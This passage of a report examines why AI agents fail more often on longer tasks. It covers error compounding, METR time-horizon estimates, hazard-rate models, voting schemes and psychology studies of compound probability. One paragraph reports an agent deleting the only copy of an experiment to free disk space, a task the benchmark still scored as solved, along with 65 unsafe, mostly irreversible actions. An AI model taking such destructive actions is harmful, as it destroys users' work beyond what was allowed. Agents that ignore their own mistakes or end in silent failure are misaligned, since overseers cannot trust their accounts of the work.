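| Share of all steps that were wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |
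| Error-free runs that pⁿ predicts | 26% | 3% |
| Error-free runs if an error depends only on the step before | 40% | 18% |
| Error-free runs in the record | 54% | 55% |

The pⁿ prediction is far too low, especially for computer use, partly because it uses an average over all steps, and most of the wrong steps occur in a few bad stretches. Whether a run stays error-free depends on the error rate after a correct step, which is 3.0% for software. Using this rate closes some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between runs. They ranged from a few steps to 200, and short runs are more likely to be error-free. Tasks also differ in difficulty, which concentrates errors in fewer runs, as in the earlier example of an agent that never errs on half of its tasks.

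Differences in difficulty also mean that the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% overstates how much one error causes the next. If some tasks were too hard for the agents, wrong steps would follow one another in those runs even if none caused the next. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of earlier errors, the paper used language models to sort mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This supports the idea that many late mistakes result from early ones, although it relies on the models' judgments about what caused each mistake.

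### Recovery and silent failure

The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 of the 2,518 runs. The agents still solved the task in 343 of these, so they failed to recover in 69.5%. In 38.5% of the 1,122 runs, the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, according to a language model that read it. Both percentages exclude the 1,396 runs with no marked mistake, so neither is a failure rate for agents in general. The paper describes its findings on recovery as directional because they rest on smaller samples than its other results.

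The average combines very different results for software and computer use. After a mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. For runs without a marked mistake, the published shares imply success rates of about 76% and 50%, respectively, so a mistake made little difference in software but a large one in computer use. The paper attributes this to feedback. Software agents usually overlooked their mistakes, but failing tests exposed the faults and passing tests confirmed the repairs. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but had less feedback on whether a repair had worked. Within each kind of work, recovery rates differed by at most two percentage points between agents that acknowledged a mistake and those that did not.

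In 588 runs, or 43% of all failures, the annotators could not identify a first mistake. The paper describes these failures as building up over several weak decisions. They are hard to explain with any per-step measure, because pⁿ gives a run a 100% chance of success when every step is right.

In about 84% of the software and computer-use runs that failed, the annotators had marked the last step correct. The paper calls these failures silent. The rate was 71% in software and 88% in computer use. A silent failure would not necessarily look like a success to a user. The category automatically includes every failure without a marked mistake, which accounts for roughly half of the total, and it could include a run that reached its step limit just after a sensible command. The 84% is better read as the share of failures that someone would miss by glancing only at the last step.

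A user who checks only whether a task was done can also miss damage. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. A safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three quarters of them irreversible. Irreversible destruction was rare in solved runs, with 3 to 14 cases depending on which model judged the runs.

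### Whether longer tasks fail faster than pⁿ

Under pⁿ, each added step removes the same proportion of the remaining successes, so the largest percentage-point losses come first. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one, and tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, an operating system, databases and a simulated robot. Success generally stayed steady or fell slowly at first, then collapsed. It collapsed after very few additions on websites, and after more on operating systems and databases. On the robot tasks, it fell steeply almost from the start.

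A plateau followed by a sharp drop suggests that the chance of failure rises as the task goes on. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to bad plans for parts of the task, limited memory and neglected instructions. In one of their examples, an agent that was told to buy only new goods set the right filter, browsed for a long time and then put a refurbished item in the basket, although the instruction was still in the text it was working from. The shape of the curve is weaker evidence of a rising failure rate than it looks, because the researchers plotted success against the number of subtasks, and an added subtask can bring one extra step or several. If the later subtasks were longer or harder than the early ones, the success of an agent with a constant error rate could also drop sharply.

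Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than pⁿ, but their results are mixed. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. Average success fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 51% on those of half an hour to two hours, and was 52% on longer tasks. To test pⁿ, they treated a long task as four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have succeeded on 33% of long ones (0.758⁴), but it managed only 22%. Their other example is also one of the weaker models. The stronger DeepSeek V3 did better than the same calculation predicts. It succeeded on 92.9% of short tasks and 85% of long ones, where pⁿ gives 74%. On tasks of more than two hours, the three best models succeeded 80% to 83% of the time.

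The assumption that a long task equals four short ones is questionable. Khanal and colleagues note that some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Their average score for partly completed work reflects this difference, falling from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

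Khanal and colleagues report that a larger share of runs on longer tasks ended before the agent had finished the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. They take this as further evidence that errors lead to more errors, but an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate them. A simpler explanation is that tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder from the start. If so, someone who judges an agent by its short tasks will overrate it on long ones even after allowing correctly for the number of steps.

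Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found that losses slowed as the task got longer. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and sheet music, and asked them to make a change and then reverse it. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. If it does both perfectly, it restores the original document, so a program can measure what the model lost without anyone writing a reference answer. The researchers ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits. Each edit took place in a fresh session, so the model could not see its earlier answers, but any damage it had already done remained in the document.

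After 20 edits, the three best models had lost a quarter of the content on average. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after the first round trip. If that loss had compounded, it would have kept 56% after ten, but it kept 71.5%. About 80% of the total loss came from large failures, in which a document lost at least ten percentage points in one round trip. GPT-5.4 caused a large failure in 13.9% of documents in the first round. At that rate, 78% of documents would have had at least one by the tenth, but 55% did. The documents that survive the early rounds are probably easier, and the later rounds repeat edits that the model has already managed. In an extended test of 100 edits, damage kept accumulating, but more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60%.

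Two of these results show that a short trial can mislead users about how an agent will perform on a long task. After one round trip with GPT-5.4, 86% of documents had no large loss, but by the end more than half of all documents had one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level after the first round trip, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

The study attracted enough attention that the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of how well content survives, not as a measure of task success or user satisfaction. It reports losses of 19% to 34% for strong models, but under 1% for Python code. In the original study, four models did slightly worse when given simple tools for handling files and running code. Microsoft responds that these tools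 are not representative of commercial products, many of which check their work and use specialised software. This fairly limits what the 25% figure shows. Few people will ask an AI to split and reassemble a ledger ten times, and those who do may have a product that compares the totals. The pattern of rare but large losses is more likely to carry over to ordinary use than the exact percentage.

These studies disagree on whether real agents succeed more or less often than pⁿ predicts, and there may be no general answer. Forgotten instructions and growing clutter make failure more likely as a run goes on. But when tasks vary in difficulty, the runs that survive are mostly on easier tasks, so failure appears less likely in later steps. Which effect is stronger depends on the tasks and the agent.

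### A million steps without an error

The Towers of Hanoi system that Meyerson and colleagues built in November 2025 removes most causes of failure late in a task. It made its million moves without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each prompt covers one move and contains the rules, a strategy, the disks' current positions and the previous move. The prompts therefore include no history of the model's errors and don't grow as the task goes on. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.

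The error rate per move was still around one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. With voting, an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted. If the votes are independent, a wrong answer is accepted about once in a billion moves, and the whole puzzle comes out right 99.9% of the time.

The researchers had to take steps to make the model's errors more independent. In a trial on 10,000 positions, the model answered each one twice and never got the same position wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, a few positions were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and that badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning, so the system discarded both kinds and asked the model again. This had little effect on the average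 error rate, but it reduced the number of positions where the first two votes were both wrong, which can lead a voting system to choose the wrong answer.

Voting helped much less when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running sum with Gemma3 12B, producing only a marginal improvement. The model answered without reasoning and worked from its previous turns, so its repeated answers probably shared many errors.

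The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The next move depends only on the position of the disks, so a fresh call can take over at any point. The strategy allows one right move at each step, and the model writes its move in a set format, so a program can count votes by exact match. The researchers also knew every correct move in advance, which let them measure the error rate and choose how large a lead in votes to require before starting. Giving each call several moves would undo much of the benefit, because whole sequences would have to match, and the computation needed to reach agreement rises exponentially with their length.

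Parts of the Lisbon trip could be put to a vote. "Which nights do these flights require?" has one answer, so several independent calls might well have caught the wrong hotel night, unless they all overlooked that the flight lands a day later. "Which hotel should I book?" is harder to vote on, since five calls could name five acceptable hotels. Meyerson and colleagues have begun testing agents that divide up a task themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers, but they leave open which tasks will be hard to divide.

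When a task can't be divided, a system can make several complete runs and keep the best, if it has a way to tell which is best. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six leading models as judges, and each found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed software or computer-use runs. A small model that the researchers trained on annotated runs did better. When it chose among five runs per task on a benchmark of terminal work, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. With three runs per task on a software benchmark, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. This approach needs runs that can be thrown away, which is easy on a test machine, but five attempts at the Lisbon trip could leave the employee with five sets of flights to cancel.

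## Benchmark measurements of success against task length

Marking every step of an agent's run takes a lot of human labour. Recording only whether each run succeeded takes less, so researchers can test agents on a wider range of tasks and measure directly how success falls with length. The tasks range from those that take a person a few seconds to those that take about 30 hours. The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems.

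### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest are questions such as which of four files is a shell script, which a person answers in about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. A program scores every task.

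METR measured a task's length by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average, timing their attempts, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. A geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks longer than about a minute succeeded. METR had no usable times for 21 tasks, so it estimated their lengths.

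Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers scored every run as a success or a failure and fitted a *logistic* curve, which is S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with a β of 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Both horizons measure how much human work a task represents, not how long the agent can run unattended.

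### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of two seconds. A later version of their paper added OpenAI's o3, which had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at the same pace.

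METR has since replaced many of the tasks and, in January 2026, enlarged the set to 228. It found faster growth, with horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The new tasks also raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. By May, the best models were becoming too capable for even this set to measure well, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

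The current figures come from longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. An increase from one hour to 27 hours over 20 months is almost five doublings, or about one every four months, although the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks.

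The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. Models asked to design new tests of AI systems produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues, but a user with a vaguely defined task has little reason to expect a 50% chance of success at 27 hours.

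Horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs and refitting the curve, so they mostly reflect which tasks happened to be in the set. They don't account for errors in the human times. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added those errors and found that the intervals widened by 14%. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every analysis. These errors therefore matter less for forecasting progress than for deciding whether to delegate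 a six-hour job, which depends on the horizon itself.

The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons. By METR's standard method, which fits a logistic curve, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about one hour. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that part of this gap came from the curve. Like other models, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. Because a logistic curve has only two parameters, h and β, those failures flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. When the analysis counted all results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to a little over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

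Opus 4.6's horizon also fell to about seven hours when METR used only the tasks it had never published. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the drop reflects how much a few tasks can move the result. Most of the drop came from a handful of long optimisation problems at which the model did unusually well.

### A half-life for agents

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a 16-hour task by working through one eight-hour stretch and then another? Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, answered this with a version of the product rule that replaces steps with minutes of human work. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute's worth of a task, however far it has got. In other words, its hazard rate is constant. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive sample, with a half-life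 equal to its 50% horizon, T:

success probability = 0.5^(t/T)

Under this formula, doubling a task's length squares the agent's probability of success. A 50% chance falls to 25%, and a 90% chance falls to 81%.

Measuring length in human time also removes the need to decide what counts as a step. An hour-long task has the same chance of success whether someone counts it as one step, six ten-minute steps, or a 20-minute step followed by 40 one-minute steps.

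The model has only one free parameter, so it makes testable predictions. The horizon at any success rate p is T multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. In METR's first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data. Exponential curves also seemed to fit the success rates of METR's agents about as well as the logistic curves did. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

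People's results did not fit a constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the result may come from pooling people of different ability. Even if each person's hazard rate were constant, the pooled rate would fall with task length, because weaker people account for few of the successes on long tasks.

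### A falling hazard rate

Ord changed position within a year. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, credits a reanalysis of METR's data that Gus Hamilton had published in January. Hamilton fitted a *Weibull* curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive, which adds a shape value k to Ord's formula:

success probability = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

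When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. The hazard rate rises with task length when k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and most were around 0.6. At that value, the hazard rate drops by about 24% each time the task length doubles. The estimate for people was about 0.37, which implies a steeper fall.

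Ord was persuaded because k was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin each time. A better fit alone would have proved little, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one. Newer models were better because their hazard rates were lower at all lengths, while k hardly changed. METR's curves also imply a falling hazard rate. When the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is between about 0.8 and 1, and a logistic curve with a β of 1 or less has a hazard rate that falls throughout.

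Under constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 99% horizon of just under nine minutes (ten hours multiplied by ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 0.0145). Under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or 0.00086, and the 99% horizon is 31 seconds. On a 20-hour task, however, the Weibull curve gives a higher chance of success, 35% (0.5^1.52) compared with 25% (0.5²) under constant hazard. The table adds a curve with the human shape and a logistic curve with an 80% horizon of two hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

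| Curve, all with a 50% horizon of ten hours | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 1 hour | Success at 20 hours | Success at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 8.7 minutes | 3.2 hours | 93% | 25% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 84% | 35% | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 0.4 seconds | 28 minutes | 74% | 41% | 31% |
| Logistic | 2.9 minutes | 2 hours | 88% | 36% | 23% |

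All four curves give 50% at ten hours, so a curve that predicts more failures on short tasks must predict fewer on long ones. Compared with them, simple compounding overestimates success on the one-hour task and underestimates it on the 40-hour task. The 0.4 seconds in the third row is shorter than any task METR has used, which is a good reason not to take the far ends of these curves literally.

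Users normally start from short tasks, though, and don't know the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a k of 0.6 and a user has seen it complete 84% of one-hour tasks. A user who ignores length will forecast 84% success on ten-hour tasks too, while one who applies the product rule, raising 84% to the tenth power, will forecast 18%. The agent actually succeeds half the time, so the first forecast is 34 points too high and the second is 32 points too low. Applying the product rule to long tasks can therefore be about as inaccurate as ignoring their length.

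### Length and difficulty

METR's data record only whether each run succeeded, not when an agent failed. These models therefore estimate the hazard rate by comparing success rates on short tasks with those on different, longer tasks, so a k below 1 does not show that an agent becomes more reliable during a run.

Ord had already noted in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could produce the same result even if the hazard rate never falls within any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of its tasks and 36 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 50% on ten-hour tasks and 36% on 20-hour tasks, which is almost exactly what a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 gives.

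Difficulty does vary this much in practice. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data for 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs at a task, the runs all succeeded or all failed. That share would have been about 60% if runs were independent and length alone set the odds. A user whose agent has just failed a two-hour task should therefore expect less than even odds of success on a second attempt.

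Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how hard each task was for AI models from the pattern of successes and failures, then compared these estimates with the human times. Longer tasks were clearly harder over the whole range, but difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. A model needed much less improvement to move from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours. Someone who had given an agent only software tasks of two to 30 minutes could therefore reasonably conclude that length made little difference, and would badly misjudge how the agent would do on a task that takes an afternoon.

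METR's long tasks exclude work that someone could easily split into independent pieces. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem. By this definition, booking forty trips is a short task repeated, so Lusser's rule applies if a travel office needs every booking to be right. If each trip independently has a 97% chance of going well, all forty will go well about 30% of the time. A 27-hour time horizon doesn't predict that figure, even if the forty trips would take a person 27 hours.

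How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to resolve issues in METR's own software as the staff who maintained the code. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. So a maintainer who could fix something in half an hour may be delegating what METR would count as two and a half to nine hours of work. A maintainer who used their own time to predict the agent's success would expect it to be far more reliable than it is, even if the success curve were accurate.

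At a given length, models also did worse on what Kwa and colleagues call messier tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment. Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of AI success. In a note on the limits of its method, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research. It also mentions an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming, in which a job's price, a rough proxy for the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically useful tasks that also found only a weak link between human time and AI success.

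### Why 99% horizons remain unknown

Many jobs are worth delegating only if the agent nearly always succeeds, so users would often care more about a 99% horizon than a 50% one. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a note on the method's limits, it estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The rule of three gives a similar number for ruling out a failure rate above 1%. METR's January 2026 set contained 228 tasks in total, ranging from one second to 30 hours.

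Running the same tasks more often would not make up the shortfall, because an agent can succeed at one task a hundred times and still fail an unfamiliar one. METR therefore wants the 300 tasks to be diverse. They would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken or unfairly scored, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

The tasks would also have to be short, perhaps only seconds or minutes long for the ten-hour agent in the table, and METR says such tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. Human times are already noisy. METR estimates that four in five individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. This error tends to make 80% horizons look too short, because an agent's failure on a task that people wrongly rated as quick counts heavily against it.

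Without such data, a 99% horizon depends on the choice of curve, and the curves fit about equally well where there are enough results to compare them. In METR's test on held-out tasks, the Weibull curve predicted results about as well as the standard logistic curve, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did slightly better than either. Ord reports that the logistic curve fitted slightly better in Hamilton's analysis, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. The Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

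The same uncertainty affects forecasts of when agents will be dependable. Ord calculated in 2025 that, with constant hazard and horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be just under two years under constant hazard and about three years under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours today would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes under constant hazard and 84 seconds under the Weibull curve.

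## Psychology experiments on compound probability and cumulative risk

Agents generally succeed less often as tasks get longer. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a simpler version of the question of whether users allow for this. They tell people the probability of each of several events, or let them learn it, then ask how likely it is that all of the events, or at least one, will happen. The events usually involve marbles or spinners, so the right answer is easy to calculate.

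### Bets on marbles

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes three of them. The first paid out if the player drew a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. The second required drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each one back before the next draw, a 48% chance (0.9⁷). The third required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, a 52% chance.

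Most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row, with a 90% chance on each draw, to an even bet. They also preferred the even bet to betting on at least one red marble in seven draws, with a 10% chance on each draw. Both times they chose the less likely event. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a compound event stay too close to the probability of its components, so they overestimate the chance of seven in a row and underestimate the chance of at least one in seven draws.

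The chances differed by only two percentage points, so these choices show the direction of the error but say little about its size.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the choices to *anchoring*, in which people start from an initial number and adjust it too little. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 for the same numbers in the opposite order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest from the result.

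In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman apply the idea to plans and complex systems. Developing a new product takes a series of steps that must all succeed, so people whose estimates stay too close to the chance of a single step succeeding will be too optimistic about the whole. A nuclear reactor malfunctions if any essential part fails, so people whose estimates stay too close to the chance of a single part failing will underestimate the risk of a malfunction. Their argument closely resembles the claim about users of agents, but they inferred it from laboratory results and did not test it on real plans or reactors.

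### How far estimates exceed the true value

Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, measured the size of the error. The main experiment had 210 participants, recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon. Most of them saw sets of three spinners, each a disc with a black sector, and estimated the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. One group received percentages instead. Average estimates were far too high, especially for the least likely events:

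| Chance of each of three events | True chance of all three | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% |

The form of the question made little difference. Estimates were about as high when people imagined winning $100, when the spinners turned one after another, and when the three events were a chemical leak from a landfill, exposure to the chemicals, and illness. Participants gave much the same answers whether the landfill was near their own home or threatened somebody else.

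These averages combine people who reasoned very differently. The chance that three events all happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, and 22% of participants respected this limit in all 12 sets. Another 23% broke it once or twice, while 27% broke it at least ten times. One set had chances of 1.6%, 21% and 60%, which multiply to 0.2%. On average, participants who broke the limit at least ten times estimated about 26% for this set, close to the mean of the three numbers, while those who broke it at most twice estimated 0.8%. For three 50% spinners, the two groups estimated 53% and 20%. So part of the sample seems to have averaged the chances, while another part did something much closer to multiplying.

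Fischhoff also had people colour in three blank spinners to produce a chosen overall probability. For a 25% chance, they coloured about 38% of each disc when they needed 63%, so the overall chance was less than 6%. Somebody who set reliability targets for the parts of a long job in this way would set them far too low.

*The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) examined the reasoning behind such errors. The experiments used both repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between them, and participants answered in either percentages or chances. People used different strategies in different situations, so a single explanation may not cover every case, but all of the strategies led to overestimates.

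### The chance of at least one failure

A long task can be described as a series of steps that must all succeed or, equivalently, as a series of chances to fail. People make a corresponding mistake with the second description, underestimating the chance of at least one failure. Fischhoff asked participants to imagine spinning 12 separate spinners, whose chances of landing in the black ranged from 0.2% to 84%. Participants expected about four arrows to land there, close to the 3.6 implied by their own estimates for the individual spinners. But they put the chance of at least one landing there at only 67%, when their estimates implied 99.6%.

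Contraception is a more familiar example of a small risk that recurs for years. *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises* (Shaklee and Fischhoff, 1990) asked people about the chance of avoiding pregnancy with various methods. According to *Understanding Cumulative Risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2010), only half of the participants realised that this chance falls steadily over time. Others thought that it stayed the same, rose, or went up and down. Those who expected a fall often underestimated how fast it would be. If a method has a 5% chance of failing each year, the chance of avoiding pregnancy for ten years is about 60%, but someone who ignores the repetition would say 95%.

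People rarely give exact answers to questions about cumulative risk. If a drug has a 5% chance each year of causing a side effect, a patient has a 77% chance of avoiding it for five years. In a 1997 study by Doyle, only one or two people in 100 answered this sort of question correctly. Someone who multiplied 5% by five and answered 75% would be marked wrong, though that answer is close enough for most decisions. It is also hard to count how many people add risks, because adding gives almost the right answer when the total is small. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) cite extensive evidence that people tend to combine information by adding, even though many rules of probability require multiplication.

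People may also be motivated to expect a good outcome. Knäuper, Kornik and colleagues (2005), in *Motivation Influences the Underestimation of Cumulative Risk*, propose that motivation, as well as faulty reasoning, leads people to underestimate cumulative risk. Fischhoff found no sign of wishful thinking, but the prizes and the landfill were imaginary, and he suggested repeating the test with real stakes. A user who badly wants an agent to finish a job by Monday may have a stronger motive for optimism than someone imagining a lottery.

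Another possibility is that people see links between independent attempts. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, asked people to imagine a button with a 1 in 100 chance of yielding a prize. If no press affects the next, the chance of at least one prize in 100 presses is 63%. Yousif and Keil suggest that people misjudge this chance because they imagine causal connections between the presses.

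*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a 2020 study of simulated flying in bad weather, concludes from this literature that accurate estimates of cumulative risk are "likely impossible for humans to accomplish unaided", and argues that software should calculate the risk for the pilot. The first claim seems too strong if it applies to everyone, since some of Fischhoff's participants came fairly close. It is more plausible for someone under time pressure who has other things to attend to.

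### Experience with the components

In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) tested whether people would estimate compound probabilities better if they had learned the odds for themselves. The 29 participants were students in Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course. They watched a computer draw 40 marbles, some solid and some striped, from each of five boxes. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given type from one box, or two given types from two boxes, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Twenty-seven of them repeated the whole procedure.

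With more experience, the students became better at ranking the combined events, and the correlation between their estimates and the true values rose from 0.41 to 0.62. But their estimates were still 17 percentage points too high on average, compared with 18 in the first round. For single draws, their estimates were only three or four points too high on average. So the students knew fairly well what was in each box, and most of the error arose when they combined the chances.

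Nilsson and colleagues explain this with a *weighted average*. In place of multiplying, a person takes a large share of the smaller probability and a small share of the larger one:

estimate = 0.8 × smaller + 0.2 × larger

For events with chances of 50% and 80%, the rule gives a 56% chance that both happen, while the true value is 40%. The rule usually ranks pairs of events in about the right order, so better knowledge of the components improves the ranking, but the estimates stay too high. A user could similarly learn which of two jobs an agent is more likely to finish and still be too optimistic about both.

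A second experiment, with 41 students, made the task less demanding. In each of three rounds, the students watched the computer draw 100 marbles from each of four boxes. While they judged the combinations, 20 students could see their own estimates for the separate boxes, and the other 21 had to rely on memory. Answers were too high by 8 percentage points on average among students who could see their estimates, compared with 20 points among those who relied on memory. The weighted average fit the answers better than multiplication did for 18 of the 21 students who relied on memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their estimates. People may average when multiplying requires them to hold too much in mind.

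By this test, multiplication described the answers of 14% to 45% of students better than averaging did, depending on the experiment and conditions. That is far more than the one or two in 100 who gave exact answers in Doyle's study, because a person's answers can be closer to multiplication than to averaging without being exact.

### Anchoring, averaging and noise

Anchoring and averaging both lead people to overestimate the chance that two or three events will all happen, but they produce different estimates for long tasks. If each step is 99% reliable, someone who anchors on that figure will lower the estimate too little as steps are added, while someone who averages the steps will estimate 99% however many there are.

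Another explanation is that people judge probabilities reasonably but with random errors. Suppose that a person estimates an event's probability P by recalling or imagining instances of it, and misclassifies each instance with probability d. The average estimate will then be

(1 − 2d) × P + d

which is too high when P is below 50% and too low when it is above. On this account, people would underestimate an agent on short tasks that it usually completes and overestimate it on long tasks that it usually fails.

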